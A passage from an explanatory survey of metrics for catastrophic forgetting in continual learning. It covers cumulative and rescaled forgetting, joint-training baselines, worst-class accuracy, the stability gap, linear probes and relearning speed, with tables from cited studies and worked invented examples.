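Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues proposed removing the effect by always testing old classes with the same options. Let $b(t,k)$ be the accuracy of the model after task $t$ on the test images of tasks 1 to $k$, when it may choose only among the classes of tasks 1 to $k$. They call this cumulative accuracy. Cumulative forgetting is the drop from its best value:

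$$f(T,k)=\max_{i\le T} b(i,k)-b(T,k)$$

averaged over all $k$ below $T$. When $k$ equals $t$, cumulative accuracy is the usual average accuracy, provided the tasks have equally many test images.

They applied both measures to their replay method on CIFAR-100, with these results in percentage points:

| Stored images per class | Ordinary forgetting, 10 tasks | Cumulative forgetting, 10 tasks | Ordinary forgetting, 20 tasks | Cumulative forgetting, 20 tasks |
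|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 4.0 | 86.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 69.5 | 1.6 | 74.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 56.0 | 0.9 | 49.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 39.9 | 0.6 |

Under the ordinary measure, forgetting is severe and explains most of the fall in average accuracy, but there is almost none under the cumulative measure. When the method kept all old images, cumulative accuracy even rose during the sequence. The researchers conclude that forgetting is not the main cause of low accuracy in class-incremental learning, and that methods should also aim for better features and more transfer between tasks.

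This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because cumulative forgetting leaves out some real damage. If training on task 2 harms task 1, then $b(2,2)$ is already low at its first measurement, and only further losses count as forgetting in that column. Only the column for $k=1$ starts before the model has trained on a later task. With five stored images per class and ten tasks, the final average accuracy was 19.1%, so the model had little accuracy left to lose.

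Restricting the options also hides errors that arise when later training pushes the scores of new classes too high. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, tested a network on the digits 0–4 after it had gone on to learn 5–9, first with all ten digits as options and then with only the old five:

| Protection against forgetting | All ten digits allowed | Only 0–4 allowed |
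|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Spectral regularization | 93.5% | 93.5% |

Spectral regularization, the paper's own method, penalises changes to the network's outputs on old images in the few directions where new training disturbs those outputs most. With elastic weight consolidation, the network could still tell the old digits apart fairly well, but it classified 98.7% of them as new digits.

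The longer list can't explain the 83-point difference between the two tests, because van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias found that joint training on all ten digits gives at least 98% accuracy. Almost all of the difference must come from training on the digits in sequence, but cumulative forgetting would not count it.

### Comparing with random guessing

*New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (Michel, Chierchia and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "setup-induced forgetting" for the part of the drop that comes from the growing list of classes. Its example is a classifier that guesses at random and never learns anything. With five tasks of two classes each, the classifier's accuracy on the first task falls from 50% to 10% as the number of possible classes grows from two to ten. The ordinary measure counts this as 40 points of forgetting on that task, and 16 on average.

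Michel and colleagues correct average accuracy $A_k$ and average forgetting $F_k$ after task $k$ by dividing each by the random classifier's value. They then rescale the results so that the largest possible value is 1. If $C_k$ is the number of classes seen so far and $K$ the number of tasks, this gives

$$RA_k=\frac{C_k}{C_K}\,A_k$$

$$RF_k=\frac{(H_K-1)(k-1)}{(H_k-1)(K-1)}\,F_k, \qquad H_k=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k$$

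The second formula requires tasks with equal numbers of classes.

Rescaled accuracy is useful for following a model through a long sequence of tasks. If a model gets only the newest task right, its average accuracy after $k$ tasks is $1/k$. This falls at the same rate as the accuracy of random guessing, so the model's rescaled accuracy stays constant. The same would be true of a model that learned the first task and then froze. On TinyImageNet split into 100 tasks, ordinary average accuracy declined for every method. Rescaled accuracy showed that GDumb, which trains only on stored images, stopped accumulating knowledge around task 25, and that simple replay stopped around task 65.

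Rescaled forgetting is less helpful. Both correction factors equal 1 after the last task, so rescaling doesn't change the final scores, which papers usually report. Michel and colleagues found that rescaled forgetting rose strongly over the sequence for naive fine-tuning and replay, while ordinary forgetting stayed fairly constant. Much of that rise comes from the formula. With ten tasks, the factor goes from 0.43 after the second task to 1 after the tenth, so rescaled forgetting would more than double even if ordinary forgetting were constant.

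A random classifier is also a poor guide to how much accuracy a good classifier should lose. The paper itself suggests defining difficulty by more than random guessing.

### Dividing by a jointly trained model's accuracy

A model trained on all the data so far faces the same growing list, so its accuracy shows how much harder the problem has become. The comparison has to use a joint model from the same step. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) divides every accuracy by one fixed number, a jointly trained model's accuracy on the first set of classes. This makes datasets easier to compare but does not correct for new classes. *Streaming LifeLong Learning With Any-Time Inference* (2023) uses a version that does:

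$$\Omega=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{A_t}{A^{joint}_t}$$

A value of 1 means the continual model does as well as joint training. *Continual Learning with Deep Streaming Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (2023) notes that higher values are possible but rare. They are more common when later classes have only a few training images each. *Does Prior Data Matter?* (2025) reports that ordinary joint training still separates the new classes poorly in that case, and that recent continual methods beat it.

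The intransigence measure includes this correction because it compares the model with one trained jointly on all tasks up to the same step. *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023), another survey, averages intransigence over all tasks and reports it alongside ordinary forgetting, which is not corrected this way. The longer list of classes therefore counts against a model in the forgetting measure but not in the intransigence measure.

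### The corrections applied to one example

Here is the full table for the model retrained from scratch, along with an invented continual model that trains on the same three tasks in sequence:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model, after task 1 | 0.95 | | | 0.95 |
| Retrained model, after task 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | | 0.80 |
| Retrained model, after task 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
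| Continual model, after task 1 | 0.95 | | | 0.95 |
| Continual model, after task 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | | 0.75 |
| Continual model, after task 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Cumulative forgetting needs extra tests with restricted options. Suppose the retrained model always scores 0.95 when it chooses among the first five classes and 0.80 when it chooses among the first ten. The continual model goes from 0.95 to 0.90 to 0.85 on the first five, and from 0.75 to 0.65 on the first ten. The measures then give:

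| Measure at the end of the sequence | Retrained model | Continual model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forgetting | 0.175 | 0.425 |
| Cumulative forgetting | 0 | 0.10 |
| Rescaled forgetting | 0.175 | 0.425 |
| Ordinary forgetting divided by a random classifier's | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Final average accuracy divided by joint accuracy | 1 | 0.86 |
| $\Omega$, the mean of this ratio over all steps | 1 | 0.93 |

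Only cumulative forgetting and the joint comparison show that the retrained model forgot nothing. Rescaled forgetting gives the model a score of 0.175, and without the final rescaling the model appears to forget twice as much as random guessing. In the joint comparison, the retrained model's ratios are 1 by definition, because the joint model's score at each step is the retrained model's own.

The two successful corrections also complement each other. On task 1, the continual model's accuracy falls by 0.50 and the retrained model's falls by 0.25, so about half of the drop would have happened even if the model had been trained on all the data. Another 0.10 is lost even when only the first five classes are allowed, so the continual model has become worse at telling those classes apart. The remaining 0.15 comes from mistaking old images for later classes more often than the retrained model does.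 This breakdown is only a rough guide, because the causes can overlap.

Khademi Nori and Kim (2024), in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, argue that such mistakes are often not forgetting either. They treat a classifier as a set of two-way decisions, one for each pair of classes. Thirteen Office-Home tasks of five classes each give 2,080 pairs. Only 130 of these (6%) are pairs within the same task, so training on one task at a time never covers the rest.

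### Whether the cause matters

A user whose model used to recognise 95% of mugs and now recognises 70% is worse off, whatever the cause. Final average accuracy with every class allowed is the right measure for this user, and correcting it for difficulty would make the model look better than it is. The ordinary forgetting measure can still help to compare methods on the same sequence, since the list of classes grows equally for all of them, although that growth may affect each method differently.

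But the right remedy depends on the cause. If a model retrained on all the data does no better, storing more old images is unlikely to help. The user needs better features, more training data or fewer classes, perhaps by merging "phone" and "mobile phone" in Office-31. If the model still separates the old classes from each other but assigns their images to new ones, adjusting the scores may be enough. If accuracy falls even when the model chooses only among the old classes, protecting the weights more strongly makes sense.

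Khademi Nori and Kim prove, assuming the objectives conflict, that an ordinary classifier trained only within tasks can't be optimal even if it forgets nothing. They recommend replaying generated examples or modelling each class separately, so that classes from different tasks can be compared.

In 2026, *TypiCore* and a paper by Wu and colleagues still reported forgetting in class-incremental tests without correcting for the number of classes, and Kim and colleagues did the same with backward transfer. Kim and colleagues also compared their results with joint training. When they froze the backbone after sequential training and retrained only the output layer, they closed 96–99% of the gap to joint training for methods with replay or distillation, but only about three quarters of it for naive fine-tuning. Most of the gap therefore could not have come from the larger number of classes, because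 the jointly trained model is tested on the same classes.

### Why domain-incremental sequences largely escape the problem

In Lao and colleagues' domain sequences, the model chooses among the same 65 Office-Home classes at every step, so a later drop in accuracy on product pictures can't come from added classes. A random classifier's accuracy stays at 1 in 65, so its forgetting is zero and Michel and colleagues' correction has nothing to remove.

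The problem can grow even when the number of labels stays the same. One network may have to handle more image styles, and fitting clip art may lower its accuracy on photographs even if it trains on both together. A label can also come to cover more kinds of object. In van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias's domain-incremental version of CIFAR-100, each label covered one class after the first task and ten after the last. Testing a jointly trained model at every step would reveal this kind of growth.

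## Weak tasks and temporary drops that the average hides

A model with 70% accuracy on each of five tasks has the same average, 0.70, as a model with 85% on four tasks and 10% on the fifth. Someone who needs the fifth task would find the second model useless. The average also leaves out earlier drops in accuracy that later recovered, because it comes from tests at the end of training.

### How bad the worst task or class can be

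No accuracy exceeds 1, so if the average over $T$ tasks is $A_T$, accuracy on the worst task must be at least

$$1-T(1-A_T)$$

If average accuracy over ten tasks is 0.95, accuracy on each task is at least 0.5. With 20 tasks, the same average could include one task with zero accuracy if the others are perfect.

Average forgetting can hide a bad task too. In one experiment in *STABLE*, a network trained on 50 two-class tasks from ImageNet-A with a constant pull towards its previous weights. It lost 11.1 points on the average old task and 60.0 on the worst. (ImageNet-A has few images per class, so chance probably exaggerates the second number.)

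Accuracy on a task is itself an average over classes. Konaté, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Toward industrial use of continual learning*, worry about this because some of them work for the tyre maker Michelin, where a classifier might inspect products. A high average is little comfort if the classifier misses one kind of defect. They propose Minimal Incremental Class Accuracy, or MICA, which is the lowest accuracy on any class seen so far:

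$$MICA_t=\min_k r(t,k)$$

Here $r(t,k)$ is the accuracy on class $k$ after task $t$. To get one number for a whole sequence, they average MICA over the steps and multiply by a weight that penalises variation:

$$WAMICA=\bigl(1-(MICA_{max}-MICA_{min})\bigr)\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}MICA_t$$

They tested three methods on CIFAR-10 in five tasks and CIFAR-100 in ten. GDumb, which trains only on stored images, served as the weak baseline. The other two were DER, which adds new parts to the network for new classes, and Weight Aligning, which combines distillation with a correction for the output layer's bias. With 20 stored images per class, the results were:

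| | CIFAR-10, average accuracy | CIFAR-10, WAMICA | CIFAR-100, average accuracy | CIFAR-100, WAMICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDumb | 46.1% | 17.4% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| DER | 67.3% | 3.0% | 66.8% | 6.3% |
| Weight Aligning | 73.4% | 6.5% | 60.7% | 6.9% |

GDumb has by far the lowest average accuracy on both datasets, but the highest WAMICA on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the three methods have almost the same WAMICA, with Weight Aligning slightly ahead. Konaté and colleagues write that GDumb is best on both datasets, but their results support this only for CIFAR-10.

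Even there, the weight may have helped GDumb. Suppose one model's MICA falls from 0.90 to 0.30 to 0.20, while another's stays at 0.20. The first model is at least as good at every step, yet its WAMICA is lower, at 0.14 compared with 0.20. GDumb trains on few images from the start, so its MICA probably had less room to fall.

The warning about averages still holds despite this objection. A WAMICA of 3.0% over five tasks is possible only if accuracy on some class fell to about 11% or lower at some point, which DER's average of 67% does not show.

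A minimum also tends to be too low, because it selects for bad luck in the test sample. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85% on each of the 31 Office-31 classes, and each class has 16 test images, as in the DSLR domain. The lowest measured accuracy would still be about 65% on average. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) reports the accuracy of the worst class and the mean forgetting over the worst fifth of classes, which should be less sensitive to one unlucky class.

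### Whether the oldest tasks suffer most

*STABLE* compared forgetting across older and newer tasks in one run of its own optimizer on the 100 two-class tasks of ImageNet-R. At the end, mean forgetting was 12.40% for the middle third of the tasks and 11.73% for the oldest third, even though the oldest tasks had been followed by the most training. The mean over all old tasks was 9.88%, which implies only about 5.5% for the newest third.

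Forgetting in this run seems to have built up over the first few dozen later tasks and then levelled off. Average forgetting over old tasks followed a similar pattern, doubling from 4.15% at the tenth task to 8.63% at the halfway point, then rising only 1.25 points in the second half. The levelling off is a little more impressive because the growing list of classes inflates measured forgetting most for the oldest tasks.

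The paper's explanation is that the optimizer holds the weights close to their values at the end of the previous task, and those weights already work for all the earlier tasks. Other methods may behave quite differently. Similar losses on old and middle-aged tasks are not in themselves a good sign, since a model that forgets everything except its newest task would have them too. This run was a success because accuracy on the oldest third of tasks was still 72.21%.

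### Testing during training

The accuracy table has one row per task. Training may update a network's weights hundreds of times between two rows, and accuracy on old tasks can fall and recover in that time. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) points out that a class can lose half its accuracy while it is absent from training and regain it before the next test, which then shows almost no loss.

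In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022), De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars tested networks after every update. They found that accuracy on old tasks often fell sharply as soon as a new task began, then partly recovered. They named this the stability gap.

To measure it, they proposed average minimum accuracy, written min-ACC. Let $a_n(j)$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after update $n$, and let $n_j$ be the last update of training on task $j$. Then

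$$\text{min-ACC}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\;\min_{n>n_j}a_n(j)$$

Worst-case accuracy, or WC-ACC, adds the final accuracy on the newest task:

$$\text{WC-ACC}=\frac1T\,a(T,T)+\Bigl(1-\frac1T\Bigr)\,\text{min-ACC}$$

It can never exceed the final average, because a task's lowest accuracy can't be above its final one. Here is an invented example in which the two are far apart:

| | Just after learning | Lowest point afterwards | End of training |
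|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Task 2 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Task 3 | 0.92 | | 0.92 |

Accuracy on the two earlier tasks fell as low as 0.02 and 0.04, so min-ACC is $(0.02+0.04)/2=0.03$ and WC-ACC is $0.92/3+(2/3)\times0.03\approx0.33$. The final average of 0.90 and backward transfer of −0.055 hide these drops and make it seem that the model forgot little. The two low points may have come at different times, so the model did not necessarily fail on both tasks at once.

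### How large the drops were

The main experiments used replay, with equal numbers of new and stored images in each batch. De Lange and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest final average, so the drops don't come from a badly tuned model. These are the minimum accuracies over five runs:

| Sequence | What changes | min-ACC, tested every update | min-ACC, tested every 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
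| Split MNIST, 5 tasks | Classes | 73.0% | 91.3% |
| Split CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | Classes | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Split MiniImageNet, 20 tasks | Classes | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| Mini-DomainNet, 4 domains | Image style | 9.6% | 15.8% |

A low minimum can also come from permanent forgetting, so it should be compared with the final accuracy. On Split MiniImageNet, the final average was 32.9%, ordinary forgetting was 32.3 points and WC-ACC was 4.1%. Accuracy on a typical old task was therefore about 63% just after learning, almost zero at its lowest point and about 31% at the end, so ordinary forgetting measures about half of the deepest drop.

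The gap grows when tasks are less alike. In a sequence of three rotated-digit tasks, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average by only 6.6 points, while the minimum fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

### Why accuracy drops and then recovers

De Lange and colleagues attribute the drop to an imbalance between two gradients. When a new task begins, the network already fits the stored images well, so their gradient is close to zero, and the new images determine almost all of the update. The stored images produce a strong gradient only after the network has started to get them wrong, so replay works partly by relearning what the network has just lost.

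The same argument applies to distillation and elastic weight consolidation. Both penalise departures from the previous network, and at the first update there is no departure to penalise. The argument applies less well to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, which blocks updates that would raise the loss on stored images but had a larger gap than ordinary replay on Split MNIST. De Lange and colleagues do not fully explain this case.

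Storing more old images may not solve the problem. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained a network on all the data from every task so far, and accuracy on the first task still dropped severely at each switch. They attribute the drops to the path that gradient descent takes through weight space.

The two-weight model of interference shows how this can happen. It starts at weights (1, 1), which fit the old example, and its new example depends only on the first weight. This time it trains on the sum of both losses, again with a step size of 0.5:

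| Updates | Weights | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.25) | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| 4 | (0.31, 1.5) | 0.018 | 0.049 |
| In the limit | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |

The old example has no gradient at first, so the first update lowers only the first weight, and the old loss jumps. Later updates raise the second weight and bring the old loss back down. Moving in a straight line from (1, 1) to (0, 2) would have kept the old loss at zero throughout.

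Real networks seem to have such paths too. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven cite earlier work that found straight, low-loss paths between the weights before and after joint training. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports something similar for two of its four algorithms. Following such a path is harder. The 2023 paper tried to do so by combining replay with gradient projection and found no clear, consistent benefit.

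### The output layer and the optimizer

Much of the drop in class-incremental tests happens in the output layer. Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (*Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, 2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in five tasks with 2,000 stored images. They compared its usual output layer with a nearest-mean classifier on the same features, using class averages computed from all the training data so far. The largest drop during a task, as a share of the accuracy before it, was 54% for the output layer and 14% for the nearest-mean classifier. When they computed the old classes' averages from the stored images alone, as a real system would have to, the nearest-mean classifier's drop was 24%.

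They tested only after each pass through the data, so both measurements could have missed shorter drops. The output layer's bias towards new classes can't be the only cause, because De Lange and colleagues also found the gap in task-incremental tests, where each task had its own output layer, and in tests where only the image style changed.

The choice of optimizer matters as well. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, gave the network all the data so far, which removes missing data as a cause. On Split CIFAR-10 they found:

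| Optimizer | Final average | min-ACC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 89.4% | 52.8% |
| Adam | 90.3% | 63.5% |
| Plain gradient descent | 89.5% | 68.7% |
| Their method, NGM-SGD | 90.6% | 79.5% |

Momentum adds part of the previous updates to each new one, which can carry the weights too far when the task changes. The final average is almost the same with or without momentum, but the minimum is 16 points lower with it. On a CIFAR-100 sequence in which the labels stayed the same, however, plain gradient descent had the lower minimum.

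NGM-SGD multiplies the weights by a factor that rises when the network's predictions become uncertain, as they do when a new task begins. This makes the updates larger but, according to the paper, also makes the loss less sensitive to them. Two simplified versions also had small drops but learned the new tasks less well, so a small stability gap, like low forgetting, can mean that the network isn't learning much.

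Another approach is to introduce the new task gradually. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, begin each task with a loss close to the old one and shift the weighting over $\tau$ updates:

$$J_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,J_{old}+\alpha\,J_{new},\qquad \alpha=\min(k/\tau,\,1)$$

where $k$ counts the updates since the switch. For Split CIFAR-10 they used a version that also gives stored images a lasting weight, and the temporary drop became much smaller. The method needs old data or some other estimate of the old loss. In their other experiments, smoothing for too long made the network worse at the new task.

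*STABLE* also treats the period just after a switch as a major source of lasting forgetting. Its optimizer pulls hardest on the weights in that period, when they move fastest. The paper tested whether Adam fails on 100 tasks because it carries over running averages of old gradients. Resetting these averages at every switch raised final accuracy only from 0.66% to 0.77%, so they can't be the main reason.

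### Whether users would ever see the drop

A company can keep its old model running while it trains a copy, and release the copy once accuracy has recovered. Its users then never see the drop, and the final average describes the accuracy they get. For a classifier updated every few months, this is a convincing reason not to worry much about min-ACC.

The argument fails when the model has to make predictions while it learns. A robot or a fraud detector might need to use new data immediately, and an old copy of the model couldn't recognize the new classes. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) measures accuracy on each incoming batch before the network trains on it, which is what a user of such a system would experience. A version that repaired old tasks only in separate offline phases scored 87.6%, while the paper's system, which replays old examples as it learns, scored 97.7%.

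Worst-case accuracy isn't a perfect guide to that experience either. In the same paper, the replay method DER++ had a worst-case accuracy 6.5 points higher than the paper's system but performed slightly worse on the incoming data, at 97.0%. Incoming data comes mostly from current tasks, so a drop on an old task matters only if someone asks about that task. Worst-case accuracy is more relevant when a single failure could be dangerous. De Lange and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the incoming data could deliberately trigger a drop.

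The drop can also affect a model that nobody uses until training ends. If a task is short, training may stop before the network has recovered, and the lost accuracy remains as ordinary forgetting. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven further argue that forgetting and relearning wastes computation and may lead to a worse final model. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't establish it.

### What testing at every update costs

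On Split MiniImageNet, each of the 20 tasks took about 200 updates and had 500 test images. Testing all the tasks so far after every update means classifying

$$200\times500\times(1+2+\dots+20)=21\text{ million}$$

images, compared with 105,000 when testing once per task. Training itself processed only about a million images, counting repeats. Classifying an image takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so the tests would cost about seven times as much as the training.

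Testing on fewer images takes less computation. De Lange and colleagues found that 1,000 images per task gave nearly the same results as the full test sets. With 100 images, the estimates were noisier and the drops looked larger, presumably because the minimum of hundreds of noisy measurements is usually one that is low by chance. A separate processor can also test a copy of the network while training continues.

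Testing less often risks missing temporary drops. On Split MNIST, testing every 100 updates missed most of the drop, and on Split CIFAR-10 it missed a fall to zero accuracy on the fourth task in two of five runs. Accuracy falls most sharply right after a task switch, so a sensible compromise is to test at every update for about the first 50 updates of each task and only occasionally after that.

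## Whether lost accuracy means lost knowledge

In De Lange and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on some old tasks fell to zero and came back within a few hundred updates. The networks were replaying stored images, so they may have relearned those tasks or may never have fully lost them. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, because a network can fail on every old image for different reasons. Each has its own test:

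| State of the network | Test |
|---|---|
| The features no longer separate the old classes | A new output layer, trained on the frozen features with labelled old images, also does badly |
| The features remain, but the output layer misreads them | A new output layer does well. If only the balance between old and new classes is wrong, correcting the class biases is enough |
| The weights are still close to a solution | The network relearns the task faster than it first learned it |

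### Training a new output layer on frozen features

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi et al., 2022) measures forgetting in a network's features with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen backbone's features using the old task's training images. Forgetting is measured as the fall in the probe's test accuracy between two points in the task sequence. The paper reports that this forgetting was often minimal, even with naive fine-tuning.

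Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, give a recent example. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with no protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero, but a new output layer on the frozen backbone reached 41.5%. They also trained probes on each of the network's four blocks:

| Block | Probe accuracy after task 1 | Probe accuracy after task 10 |
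|---|---|---|
| 1, nearest the input | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 66.3% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 60.3% |
| 4, nearest the output | 61.6% | 46.8% |

They conclude that forgetting is primarily a failure to access knowledge that the network still has. However, the comparison favours this conclusion because the probe chooses among only the ten classes of the first task. The network must have had later classes to choose from as well, since random guessing among ten would score about 10% rather than zero. Part of the gap between zero and 46.8% therefore comes from restricting the probe to the first task's classes.

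The experiment also has no control network that never trained on the first task. In the first two blocks, probe accuracy rose during nine tasks that contained none of the first task's classes, so that rise can't be memory of the first task. The network was presumably learning features useful for photographs in general, and these could account for much of the 46.8% too.

### Features that other tasks would have taught anyway

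Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, trained a network on a sequence of 19 tasks, each with five classes from MiniImageNet. For each of the first nine tasks, they added the missing control, a second network trained on the same sequence without that task, and compared probes on the two networks.

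Just after the first network had learned the task, its probe was 12 to 23 points ahead. By the end of the sequence, the lead had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points, too small given the errors to be sure that any of it was real. Training on the other tasks alone would therefore have given the network almost everything the probe could still recover.

They also propose dividing the loss on a task by what the network gained from training on it:

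$$\frac{a(j,j)-a(t,j)}{a(j,j)-a(j-1,j)}$$

Suppose that output accuracy on a task is 20% before training on it, 85% just after and 25% at the end, while probe accuracy goes from 70% to 85% to 71%. Output accuracy rose 65 points and then fell 60, while probe accuracy rose 15 and then fell 14. The probe lost far fewer points, but both lost more than 90% of their gain. In the experiments, forgetting measured as the share of the gain lost was about as severe in the features as at the output, except for the first few tasks.

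Among the protections tested, distillation preserved some features specific to an old task, but replay with 20 images per class did not clearly do so.

Training a new probe after each task also hides how far the features have moved. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) compares probe accuracy with and without a linear map that translates the new features back into the old ones. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, each split into two tasks, the map restored most of the lost accuracy on the first task. For every method except distillation, some of the loss remained, which suggests that part of the information was lost and the rest had moved.

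### How much of the loss is in the output layer

Replay needs a much smaller memory to protect a network's features than to protect its output layer. Lanzillotta and colleagues varied the size of the memory and found that a small one was enough to keep old classes separable by a probe. The network's own output layer did worse than the probe until the memory held nearly all the old data.

Their explanation is that long training pulls the features of each class's stored images into a tight cluster. Many boundaries separate these clusters perfectly, but most of them cut through the more widely scattered features of the old images that are not in memory. The output layer can therefore classify every stored image correctly and still misclassify many old images that are not stored.

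Kim and colleagues found a similar split in language models, where retraining only the output layer closed most of the average gap to joint training. The results varied widely between datasets, though. For models trained with naive fine-tuning, this retraining closed the whole gap on the relation-extraction dataset TACRED but left about 44 points on FewRel, another relation-extraction dataset.

They also checked whether texts with the same label still formed clusters in the backbone's features, which requires no trained classifier. By this measure, the features had changed more than the probes suggested, but much less than output accuracy had. A probe can adapt to features that have moved or weakened, so its score can stay the same even when the features change.

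### When a shared shift hides the old answers

Sometimes the network still ranks the old classes correctly among themselves, and correcting the class biases is enough to restore accuracy on them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied similar damage in language models, which partly reversed without retraining on the lost facts. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on biographies of new people whose answers overlapped with B's. Recall of the A facts collapsed before the model had learned the new ones, then partly recovered, and later slowly declined. No A fact appeared in training again, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse.

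A small two-layer model reproduced the pattern. Each fact has an input vector, its key, and all keys share a component of strength $\alpha$. Training on new facts then moves the hidden state $h$ of every old fact in the same direction:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the new facts' losses with respect to their hidden states. Adding one vector to all the hidden states raises the scores of the new answers for every old fact, much as a bias would. When accuracy on A was lowest, the correct answer to most A facts still scored highest among the answers found in A.

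The recovery depends on a normalization step, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large shared shift shrinks the part of the state that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with recalling those too, so further training reduces it. Without normalization, recall never recovered. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, recall declined gradually instead of collapsing.

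An image classifier probably can't rely on this kind of recovery. The pretrained language model recovered the old facts only when the people in the new facts gave no clue to the answers, whereas a photograph of a lamp strongly indicates the label "lamp". But the experiment shows that accuracy can be near zero while the knowledge is largely intact.

### What class probabilities show at 0% accuracy

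Accuracy records only whether the correct class came first. Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *The Gentle Collapse*, propose measures that use the rest of the network's output. True-label rank is based on the position of the correct class when all $C$ classes are sorted by probability:

$$TLR = 1-\frac{\text{rank}-1}{C-1}$$

It is 1 if the correct class comes first and 0 if it comes last. The confusion margin compares the probability of the correct class with the highest probability:

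$$CM = 1+p_{true}-p_{max}$$

Both are averages over the test images. In the paper's example, two models misclassify an image whose correct class is the first of four:

| | Probabilities of the four classes | True-label rank | Confusion margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.48, 0.49, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Model B | 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.15 | 0 | 0.35 |

Accuracy is zero for both, but model A was nearly right.

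To see whether such differences occur in practice, Anwar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with replay on CIFAR-100, split into five tasks of 20 classes, and tested each class after every pass through the data. In 31 cases a class had exactly 0% accuracy. The middle half of the confusion margins ran from 0.32 to 0.50, and one reached 0.85. The median true-label rank was 0.65. They conclude that the measures distinguish degrees of forgetting that accuracy can't.

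The measures vary, but it is less clear that they vary with what the network has retained. In the same 31 cases, the probability of the correct class was mostly between 0 and 0.01, so few of them can have resembled model A. At such low probabilities, the confusion margin is almost exactly $1-p_{max}$, so it mainly reflects how much probability the network gave its wrong answer.

A true-label rank of 0.65 among 100 classes corresponds to about 36th place. That is above the middle, but classes the network has not yet trained on may fill the bottom places. After two tasks, for example, a class ranked last among the 40 seen but ahead of the other 60 would score 0.61.

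The measures were useful for choosing which stored images to replay. Using a logarithmic version of the measure to give more replay to classes whose rank was changing raised final accuracy from 36.3% to 41.7%. Using the ordinary training loss instead gave 41.4%. Showing that the measures detect surviving knowledge would require checking whether classes with higher scores are also quicker to relearn.

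### How quickly a network relearns

Hermann Ebbinghaus measured human forgetting in 1885 by how much faster people relearned material they could no longer recall. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied this measure to neural networks in 1989, when they repeated the addition experiment.

Ashley measured relearning on handwritten digits. A network with 100 hidden units learned ones and twos, then threes and fours, then ones and twos again, one image at a time. It moved on once its running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five images in a row. Training on threes and fours lowered its accuracy on ones and twos from 95.6% to 8.1%, but it relearned ones and twos in an average of 49 images, compared with 117 the first time.

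The earlier training on ones and twos had left something useful behind, even though accuracy on them was below the 25% expected from guessing among four digits. General familiarity with digits doesn't explain the speed of relearning, because networks trained on threes and fours first needed 143 images to learn ones and twos.

Relearning and accuracy can disagree about which training method forgets least. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared four optimizers, including RMSProp, which adjusts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients. Ashley's thesis gives these figures for the digits, averaged over 500 runs:

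| Optimizer | Accuracy on ones and twos after the second task | Images to learn them | Images to relearn them | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp | 26.4% | 60 | 49 | 1.80 |
| Plain gradient descent | 7.7% | 106 | 52 | 3.43 |
| Adam | 2.0% | 83 | 136 | 0.67 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 1.8% | 136 | 155 | 1.18 |

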